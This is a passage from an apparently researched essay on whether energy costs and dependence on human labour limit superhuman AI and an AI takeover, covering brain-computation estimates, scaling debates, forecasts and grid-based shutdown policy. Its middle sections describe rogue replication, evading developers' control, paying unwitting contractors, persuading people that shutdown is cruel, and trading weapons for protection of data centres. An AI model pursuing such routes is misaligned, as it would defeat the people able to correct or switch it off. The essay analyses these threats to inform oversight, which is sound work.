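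A deeper problem is that they come close to making the conclusion true by definition. If only brain-like quantities of computation count as intelligence, then a machine that uses far less can't be intelligent, whatever it does. People who worry about AI care whether a system can break into a bank or design a virus, and a system that could do so would be just as dangerous if it used too little computation to count as intelligent.

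Sandberg's argument doesn't show that superhuman AI will need little energy, either. The brain runs on 20 watts, which proves that one efficient design exists, but he says that a machine could do the same mental work far more or far less efficiently, and that we can't tell which until we understand intelligence.

### How much computation a brain does

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, brains don't do this kind of arithmetic, so any estimate of a brain's FLOP/s involves some conversion. One method counts each firing of a neuron, or each signal across a connection, as one operation. Another estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the cells.

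Estimates of the computing power needed to match or imitate a human brain vary enormously. Carlsmith reviewed the proposals in 2020 and favoured 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and uses 10¹⁶. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites an influential 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, in which the estimates for imitating a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. That range is so wide because nobody knows whether a faithful copy must reproduce only the pattern of neurons firing or every detail down to individual molecules.

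The table uses Forethought's efficiency of 10¹³ operations per joule to convert some of these figures into power, and then into the number of brains that computers could imitate with 946 megawatts.

| Operations per second | Where the figure comes from | Power for one brain | Brains per 946 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's preferred estimate | 100 watts | 9.5 million |
| 10¹⁶ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1 kilowatt | 950,000 |
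| 10¹⁸ | Median of estimates collected by AI Impacts, as Sandberg reports it | 100 kilowatts | 9,500 |
| 4 × 10²³ | Implied by Stiefel and Coggan's scaled-up simulation | 44 gigawatts | About a fiftieth of one |
| 10³⁰ | Top of the 2008 range | 10¹⁷ watts | About a hundred-millionth of one |

The first row would take about as much power as an old-fashioned light bulb, and the last would take more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Anyone can therefore get a reassuring or an alarming answer by choosing a row. Sandberg made this complaint when he wrote that assuming a number of operations and calculating the energy they need "will give you any answer you want". The table also overstates how efficient the machines would be, because real chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives, and a detailed simulation of cells probably couldn't use the low-precision arithmetic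 behind Forethought's figure.

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases in more detail. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five electrically separate parts, and its connections briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They found that simulating a human brain in either way would take a large computer cluster, but no more than one like the original Colossus, which had 100,000 chips. At 700 watts each, those chips draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Stiefel and Coggan's scaled-up simulation would need about a million times as much power to run at normal speed.

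This doesn't mean that anyone could run a digital person today. Both cases leave out the chemicals that adjust the brain's activity as a whole, and the long-term changes in connections between neurons through which people form new memories. The estimates also assume that the chips can exchange data fast enough, which Zanichelli and colleagues think may not be true. AI companies aren't trying to copy brains, so the energy needed to do so is at best a rough guide to what their systems will need.

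### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

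Computers constantly erase information. A program that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 has lost information, because 1 and 4 would have given the same result. That lost information must become disorder somewhere else, in practice as heat.

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) puts the energy of a single switch in a modern chip at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times the limit. Whole calculations are further from the limit, since each one takes many switches and also uses energy to fetch numbers from memory. Forethought estimates that an operation on two eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Eight are lost because two numbers go in and only one comes out, and a couple more are lost in the steps in between. The limit would then allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times today's 10¹³.

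Most of that room for improvement may be out of reach. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present type of chip can improve by a factor of only about 200. The remaining factor of 15,000 would need hardware that nobody sells. On the page for *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the blog post behind his paper, Sandberg extrapolated the trend in efficiency and found that computers would reach the Landauer limit around 2048, but such trends often slow well before they reach a physical limit. In principle, "reversible" computers that never erase anything could go below the Landauer limit, though they would still use energy to correct errors.

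None of this prevents a machine from matching a brain. At the limit, 10¹⁶ operations a second would take about a third of a milliwatt, roughly 1/60,000 of the power the brain uses. Takahashi concludes that the laws of physics don't prohibit an ordinary device that computes as much as a brain, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional digital computers would take a great deal of energy. The claim that physics forbids superhuman AI therefore has very little support, and the real argument is about engineering and money.

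The limit also exposes a problem in the Erasi equation. At body temperature, 12 watts is enough power to erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits a second. Stiefel and Coggan's simulation, run at normal speed, would carry out about 4 × 10²³ operations a second, each erasing several bits. Unless neurons do nearly all their computing reversibly, which nobody has shown, the simulation does at least a hundred times more irreversible computing than the brain could. Most of the simulation's work must therefore be overhead from imitating biology on a digital machine, which a system that thinks in some other way wouldn't need.

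### Forty-seven million brains

How wasteful AI looks beside humans depends on how much of a person's energy use is counted. The Colossus 2 data centre can draw 946 megawatts. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so this is enough power for about 47 million brains, roughly the population of Spain. A whole body uses about 100 watts, and at that rate the data centre matches fewer than 10 million people. If heating, transport and everything else are included, an American uses nearly 10 kilowatts, and the data centre matches about 100,000 people.

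These comparisons also leave out how much work gets done. Watts measure how fast something uses energy, and a data centre may be serving millions of users at once. A fairer measure is the energy used per completed task, including failed attempts. If an agent succeeds once in four tries, each success uses four tries' worth of electricity.

Few public figures exist for the energy an AI system uses per answer. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. A person who needs ten minutes to write an equally good answer therefore uses about fourteen times as much energy as Gemini, counting the brain alone. The estimate is Google's own, is more than a year old and covers short exchanges.

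Agents that work for hours use far more energy. Suppose one job takes as much computing as 10,000 of those prompts. It would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a human brain for five days. The agent would therefore use less energy than a person's brain if the job would have taken the person a month, but more if it would have taken an afternoon.

Google's figure also leaves out training. If a company used the whole of Colossus 2 for 100 days to train one model, it would consume about 2.3 terawatt-hours, as much as 430,000 human brains use in their first thirty years. But the company could copy the trained model as often as it liked, whereas each generation of people has to learn everything again. If the copies did a billion tasks a day for a year, training would add about 6 watt-hours to each task. Machines already use less energy per task than people for some kinds of work, so energy alone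 seems unlikely to rule out their use for others.

### Electricity as a brake on growth

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of global electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 per cent. AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and thought that share could perhaps grow a hundredfold.

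The agency's projected increase equals 60 gigawatts of continuous demand, or 64 sites like Colossus 2 running at full power. The world can generate that much extra electricity in six years, but getting it to where it is needed is harder. A company can build a data centre in a year or two, while the agency says a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. It warned that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects could face delays.

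AI companies were already short of power in late 2025, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his main problem was no longer a shortage of chips and that he might end up with chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. The biggest sites are still approaching a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. But the power shortage means that a company can't multiply its computing power tenfold in a few months just because it has the money or an AI system has advised it to. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion within weeks has to explain how it would happen mostly on hardware that is already connected.

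Better software is the obvious answer to energy limits, and Forethought thinks it could eventually make computing about a trillion times more effective. The estimate is fragile because it starts by comparing the computing needed to train a future model with what a human brain does in a lifetime, using Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If brains do 10¹⁸ operations a second, the expected gain would be a thousand times smaller. That would still be a very large gain, and it wouldn't require new power stations.

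Large power needs also make training conspicuous. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a grid connection or its own generators, along with planning permission and a great deal of cooling equipment, so outsiders can find such sites and rank them by size. This is useful for anyone who wants to enforce a treaty. It is much less useful for finding a model after training. A copy can run on a few racks of chips, each drawing perhaps 100 kilowatts, and nothing about a building with that demand would attract an inspector. So energy gives governments a good way to watch who builds the most powerful systems and a poor way to find a stolen or escaped copy. (Who would keep the power stations and chip factories going for such a copy is a separate problem.)

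### Dettmers's case against further scaling

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is an expert on making AI models run on less hardware. He thinks the energy costs that now slow AI progress will soon stop it. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, he complains that people who predict superintelligence treat computing as abstract when it is a physical process.

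A chip has to do arithmetic and move data to where the arithmetic happens. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic take very few resources. Moving data is harder to improve because, according to Dettmers, the resources it takes grow with the square of the distance. Chips keep small stores of data next to the processor and larger ones further away. The larger stores use the same technology and are slower only because the signals have further to go. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but they couldn't feed it data fast enough to make it useful.

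Measurements of supercomputers support him on this point. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American machine from 2024. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only about 540 times the memory.

Dettmers also thinks that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because new ideas increasingly refine old ones. His example is physics, where individuals once made great discoveries but experiments now cost billions and often resolve few questions. Takahashi similarly argues that many problems become exponentially harder as the number of variables grows, so a system that multiplies its computing power may predict only slightly further ahead than its rivals.

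AI companies could sustain this as long as each dollar bought much more computing every few years. Dettmers says those gains have ended. He thinks graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-off improvements, such as faster memory and arithmetic with fewer digits. Precision has already fallen from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, which leaves little room for further cuts. He still sees gains from arranging whole racks of chips better, but not enough to change his conclusion.

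Some simple arithmetic shows what would follow. Suppose every further step in ability takes ten times as much computing, and chips never improve again. Starting from 946 megawatts, the next step takes 9.5 gigawatts and the one after that 95. The third takes 946 gigawatts, nearly four fifths of American generating capacity. Companies might manage two more steps at colossal expense, but not a third. A 200-fold improvement in chips would allow two more, which is why it matters so much whether Dettmers or Epoch AI is right about them. (They may both be partly right, since he is talking about performance per dollar and Epoch about performance per joule.)

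The best-known reply comes from Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for Together AI, a company that sells AI computing. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10. Fu adds that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect what the newest chips make possible. When he and Dettmers debated the subject on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the bottleneck between processor and memory, while Fu stressed the performance that companies leave unused.

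Fu is right that chips are underused, but raising their use from 20 to 60 per cent would only triple the computing, which is less than half of a tenfold step, and would be another one-off gain of the kind Dettmers describes. Chips also stand idle partly because data doesn't reach them fast enough, so the low figures support Dettmers's diagnosis even though they count against his conclusion. Together, the two arguments suggest that growth will get harder over the next several years, but we can't tell from them exactly when it will stop.

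Dettmers is least convincing when he applies the same reasoning to the brain. He argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support herself and a child with a larger brain. Food may limit animal brains in this way, but a data centre can draw more power from the grid, and Colossus 2 already draws millions of times more than any brain.

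It is also hard to tell from Dettmers's argument where the ceiling lies. After two or three more steps, AI might still be worse than the best people in most fields, or it might be much better than them in all. A system could also be dangerous without being better than people at everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on hardware that existed in July 2026, and they would be just as good at hacking if chips never improved again. Dettmers does not doubt that present systems are useful. A month after announcing that AGI would not happen, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of all code and text, and that an AI model had written over 95 per cent of the announcement, mostly from his dictation.

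## Whether an AI system could supply and maintain itself without people

An AI system needs electricity, computers, money to pay for them, repairs and replacement chips. People currently supply all of these, and some sceptics conclude that people could defeat a hostile AI system simply by withholding them.

### A strong player in a lost position

An AI system that starts with no hands, land or power stations might be too weak for its intelligence to save it. Chess programs can be in a similar position. The best ones beat every human player, but a club player with a king and a rook will beat any program that has only a king, because the program has no good moves left.

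The comparison works because that endgame is so simple. A beginner can learn the winning method in an afternoon and sees every move the opponent makes. A large head start would be much less safe on a board with millions of squares, a short clock and rules too complicated for anyone to remember, especially if the program could turn one piece into two. The world economy is closer to this larger game. Some people could also side with the AI system because they want what it offers.

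### From the mine to the running chip

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do by themselves, proposed a demanding test of self-sufficiency. AI passes if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after "every human being suddenly dropped dead". Ability alone is not enough, because a system clever enough to run the power grid would still fail if people were running the grid when they died.

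In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies the same test to single industries by asking how far output would fall if the people left. In every major industry, it would always have fallen by 100 per cent. Combine harvesters make farmers far more productive, but they would harvest nothing without farmers. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can only just keep producing without people. Later comes "parity", when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and finally "supremacy", when output would rise if the people left.

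The table follows the main links in the production of AI.

| Link | What machines already do | What people still do | Could it run without people today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining quartz and metals | Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines | Repairs, blasting, dealing with surprises | No |
| Building chip-making machines | Machine tools cut many of the parts | Specialists assemble, install and adjust them | No |
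| Making chips | Automatic carriers move silicon wafers between machines | Engineers supply materials and correct faults | Not for long |
| Generating electricity | Solar panels and control systems need little attention | Crews deliver fuel and repair lines | For a while, in places |
| Running a data centre | Software moves work away from failed computers | Technicians replace parts and fix the cooling | Until too much breaks |
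| Improving the AI itself | Agents write much of the code | Researchers choose directions and rescue stuck projects | Perhaps briefly |

Cotra thinks AI systems are close to being able to do AI research adequately without people, although she would expect agents left alone today to get stuck within weeks. They are much further from being able to run the physical parts of the supply chain. Chips are probably harder to replace than electricity, since rooftop solar panels keep generating power for 25 to 30 years.

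However, a robot economy might not need to copy today's chip industry, which people designed to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply, not to keep its supply chain short. A robot economy could use slower production and worse chips if that meant fewer suppliers. It would then have less computing power, and so fewer or slower copies of the AI, but a small population that can maintain itself still meets Cotra's definition.

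### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

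Lee's scepticism comes partly from watching delivery robots. Six years before the conversation, he saw small wheeled robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but suspects a combination of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Humanoid robots are far more complicated. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when it is cut. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying.

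Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and Lee concedes that clumsy robots could do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable. People might only have to adapt existing machines so that such robots could operate them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

Humanoid robots are also scarce. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or marketing because they couldn't do much useful work. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

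Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand becomes almost unlimited at the end of 2027. They think factories could be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if the supply of reducers grows quickly. To make 10 million a year, companies would need about twenty very large factories, about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. So even a very fast expansion would begin with many human workers, who could refuse to take part if they saw a reason to.

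A lack of practical knowledge may limit an AI system as much as a lack of robots. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on these jobs because chips are so profitable, and that systems good at learning could work out the rest by trial and error.

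Lee's examples are good evidence of how slowly human engineers make robots reliable, but weaker evidence of what would happen if AI systems far better than those engineers did the work, as Cotra expects. She also thinks such systems might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way to sustain itself without people, but thinks it could take decades. The case for a short timetable therefore depends heavily on AI first becoming much more intelligent.

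### Renting instead of building

An AI system wouldn't need its own chip factory to keep running for just the next year. It could rent computers, as start-ups do. Researchers call it rogue replication when an AI system runs copies of itself on computers outside its developer's control and finds the money to pay for them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures some of the skills an AI system would need to sustain itself without people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 simplified tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy of themselves on a new computer and keeping it there.

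A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage without being noticed. A system with an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert somebody. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that the institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

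Those results are more than a year old, and AI agents have improved since. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents used inside AI companies were plausibly able to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge. But agents hidden on a company's own computers would still depend on the company to pay for electricity and replace broken parts.

Copies of a model running outside its developer's control would have to pay for their own computing. Suppose each copy needs eight chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each (the figures are invented). One copy would cost $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year, and ten thousand would cost about $1.75 billion a year. Honest work might not cover this, because customers could buy the same model's services from its developer, which has better hardware and no need to hide. Fraud might bring in more money but would attract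 investigators.

Surviving on a small scale would probably be much easier for a rogue system than growing. A few copies could still do serious damage before they had to pay for the servers they ran on, for example by breaking into hospitals' computers.

### What dependence protects against

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that an AI system that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. The sceptics' argument is most convincing here, because a system that killed everyone while it still needed them would soon stop running.

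In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND lists four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of wiping people out;
- control of the physical means, such as chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on without people.

An AI system trying to kill everyone would need to be able to maintain itself without people, because society would collapse before everyone was dead. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the system would have to keep hunting them with no one to run its power stations.

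An AI system's dependence on people gives it a reason to spare them, but doesn't physically prevent a mass killing. A system whose goal ended on Friday might have no reason to protect its electricity supply for the following week. Another might wrongly predict that its robots could keep it running without people.

AI systems' dependence on people matters much less to the risk of losing control of them. A medieval king needed peasants to grow his food and smiths to make his armour, which gave him good reason to keep them alive but didn't put them in charge. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Lee agrees that an AI system could in theory run a society by telling people what to do through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would accept this, and hopes they wouldn't.

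People might help to keep an AI system running even if none of them wanted humanity to lose control. A system with money could pay contractors who never learned who employed them, and to them the work might look like an ordinary job. It could also persuade people that switching it off would be cruel or dangerous, or offer a government new medicines and weapons in return for protecting its data centres.

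Withdrawing supplies also takes organisation. In the winter of 1973–74, British coal miners refused to work overtime, and the government restricted most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The miners had a union, knew whom they were fighting and agreed on what they wanted. The people who keep an AI system running include chip engineers in Taiwan, electricians in Texas and miners in Chile, most of whom have never met. Many would lose their wages if they stopped work, and they would all have to recognise the danger at about the same time.

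Still, a loss of control is less likely to be permanent if the AI system depends on people. People whose work is essential can bargain, as the miners did, and may later regain control. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system in control needn't hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That assumes it could keep control for that long, which is uncertain while it needs millions of people to cooperate every day.

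Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and would like somebody to measure and track this number. If it fell to a few thousand, willing or frightened helpers might be enough to keep the systems running. Lee doubts that it could fall so far without much better robots, because the jobs that machines can't do are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be at the mine.

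### If people automate the chain themselves

People might make AI self-sufficient without any system tricking them into it. A company that replaces its night shift with robots saves money, and one that refuses may lose business to its rivals. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate its own production within a couple of years of the technology becoming good enough.

The research organisation Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that might follow. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, who might produce about ten times as much as they do now. Forethought gets this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better management and a twofold gain from more people doing manual work, then rounding down. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots.

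The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that fully automated production could double it in about a year, even with today's physical technology. One of its calculations uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories could produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth in about two years. Forethought thinks good AI management might make this two to four times faster, but that the starting figure is somewhat optimistic.

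Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, and the world starts with 10 million robots and a doubling time of one year, there would be 80 million robots after three years. The next three doublings would take six months each, bringing the total to 640 million after four and a half years. The three after that would take three months each, bringing it to more than 5 billion after five and a quarter years.

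If the pattern continued, the number would become infinite after six years, so the assumptions must fail at some point. Forethought accepts that energy and materials set a limit, but thinks doubling times could fall to days or weeks before growth reaches that limit. It bases these figures on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

The estimate of about a year for the first doubling is more useful than anything after it, but it could easily be wrong. American manufacturers also make beer, medicines and paper, which don't help build robots. The $5.4 trillion excludes the cost of the mines, ports and power stations that factories depend on. The slowest-growing essential part would limit overall growth, so if the supply of chip-making machines doubled only every five years, most of the new robots would eventually have no chips. Animals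 are also a poor guide to how fast this growth could be, because a rat grows from food that other organisms have already made.

The industrial explosion could happen much more slowly than Forethought thinks and still end human bargaining power. If robots took forty years to replace miners, electricians and chip engineers, a misaligned system that had waited could then manage without them. RAND warns of the more immediate danger that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. Such a takeover is less likely if the robots run different software and have physical switches that no update can override, but somebody would have to pay for both in advance.

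### Who pays for the data centres

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker (not the Arvind Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*), thinks the market would prevent an AI takeover, and he compares stories of takeover to perpetual motion machines. Liron Shapira, who interviewed him for the podcast *Doom Debates*, says Narayanan sees AI as a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre. Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year, but says the physical world moves too slowly for any one system to take control of the future.

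He is right that intelligence alone can't produce a data centre, because construction takes time and money, and investors may stop paying if they see no return. This is a good objection to the claim that a system starting with nothing could take over within days. The comparison with perpetual motion is less apt, since a machine that uses sunlight and raw materials to build another machine breaks no law of physics, and plants reproduce in much the same way.

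The need for a paying customer also protects people less than Narayanan suggests, because customers pay for useful work and a misaligned system can do useful work for years. If it runs a profitable bank, the profits will pay for its data centre and give the owner a reason to ignore small signs of trouble.

Competition could make it harder for any one AI system to take over, because rival systems would compete for the same chips and might expose one another's crimes. But it also pushes companies to hand decisions to AI faster than they would like, since a firm that keeps people in charge of every purchase may lose to one that doesn't. People could then lose control of the economy even if no single AI system dominates it, with every company afraid to be the first to switch its systems off.

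### Cutting the power

Governments could make better use of AI's dependence on people if they prepared before an emergency. Operators of large data centres have to apply for a grid connection, and the authorities can attach conditions to it. These conditions could require the operator to disclose who uses the computers, allow inspections and show that it can shut the site down safely.

Some governments already do part of this for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Quebec's electricity company has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment, and can charge customers who mine after saying they wanted the power for something else. Ireland requires new data centres to provide generating capacity. The European Union makes operators report their energy use each year if their computers can draw more than 500 kilowatts. These rules show that officials can ask what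 a building does with its electricity and make access depend on the answer.

Shutting down a dangerous AI system in an emergency would be difficult. The data centre running it may also handle hospital records and card payments, so cutting the power could hurt many people. Officials would need to know beforehand which computers they could safely turn off. Operators with their own gas turbines could keep running after the grid connection was cut, and a shutdown in one country would not stop copies of the system abroad. Rules on private generators and agreements with other countries would help, but both take years to arrange.

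Electricity is also easier to produce than advanced chips, so controlling it is less effective than controlling chips at stopping a determined developer. It works best against large, known sites whose owners obey the law. Companies build the most capable systems at such sites, so the ability to shut them down is valuable if officials are willing to use it. Officials will find that harder each year if hospitals, banks and the government come to rely on the same machines.

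## How soon and how likely: forecasts, surveys and measured trends

Governments need time to prepare to switch off a dangerous AI system, so it matters how soon one could exist. Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. Most quoted dates are for AI reaching some level of ability, and very few are for a disaster.

### Time horizons

METR publishes the best-known measurement of how fast AI agents are improving. Its researchers timed skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, hired for the purpose, on most of a set of a hundred or more tasks. They then gave the tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion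 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run by itself.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though METR later corrected a mistake that had raised recent values by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data.

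An agent that fails half the time needs a lot of checking. At an 80 per cent success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 70 minutes. Success also depends on more than task length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR can no longer measure the best models properly. In May 2026 it estimated the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview starts failing half the time. It put this at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks give unreliable results above that level. Researchers need plenty of tasks that a model fails to make this estimate. When the model completes nearly all of them, they have to extend the curve beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate substantially. This was already a problem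 with Opus 4.6, whose 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When Metavert checked in October, METR's page had logged no update since May, so it had no figures for the stronger models released after that.

The speed of the trend is also uncertain. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's January figures give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach one working month (about 167 hours) after 3.8 more doublings, in January 2027 at the fastest of these rates or spring 2028 at the slowest. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2027 or mid-2030. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the same data, forecasts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and can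 no longer grow so quickly.

Even a horizon of a year wouldn't mean AI could do any job for a year. METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have answers a computer can score. Agents do worse on messier work. METR also compares them with someone like a new hire, who knows far less about a project than the people already working on it.

### AI systems doing AI research

The forecasters who give the earliest dates pay most attention to AI's progress in software, because software is a large part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

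OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

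In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) independently tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, though they fit OpenAI's account, in which people still choose the questions.

It has also become harder to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so timing a single task no longer captures the benefit.

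For AI research to become self-sustaining, each generation of AI would have to speed up work on the next so much that progress kept accelerating without more people or chips. The 2026 evidence suggests this hasn't happened yet. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times faster, though the gain could be larger if the company shifted towards the kinds of work Claude does well. A self-sustaining loop should also have made Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, rise faster and faster, but it rose at a fairly steady 14 points or so a year between September 2024 and September 2026.

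This is only modestly reassuring. By the same arithmetic, AI that did 90 per cent of the work instantly would make research ten times faster. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. The remaining work is probably the hardest to automate, so we can't simply extrapolate from that rise, but a company could still go from a small speed-up to a large one without much warning.

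### Dates for different events

AI 2027, the April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, describes AI systems that automate first programming and then AI research, with superintelligence soon afterwards. Pinker notes that 2027 was the forecasters' "modal" year, meaning the most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 to 2029 and 8 to 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030.

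The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since moved its dates later and then earlier. In December 2025 its new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier again after estimating that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. These revisions are reasonable responses to new evidence, but a forecast that moves by years within a few months can't support precise plans.

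Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has two popular questions on when general AI will arrive. The first, on "weakly general" AI, requires one system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. The second requires a much harder Turing test, expert-level answers in many subjects, good programming, and the ability to assemble a model car from its instructions.

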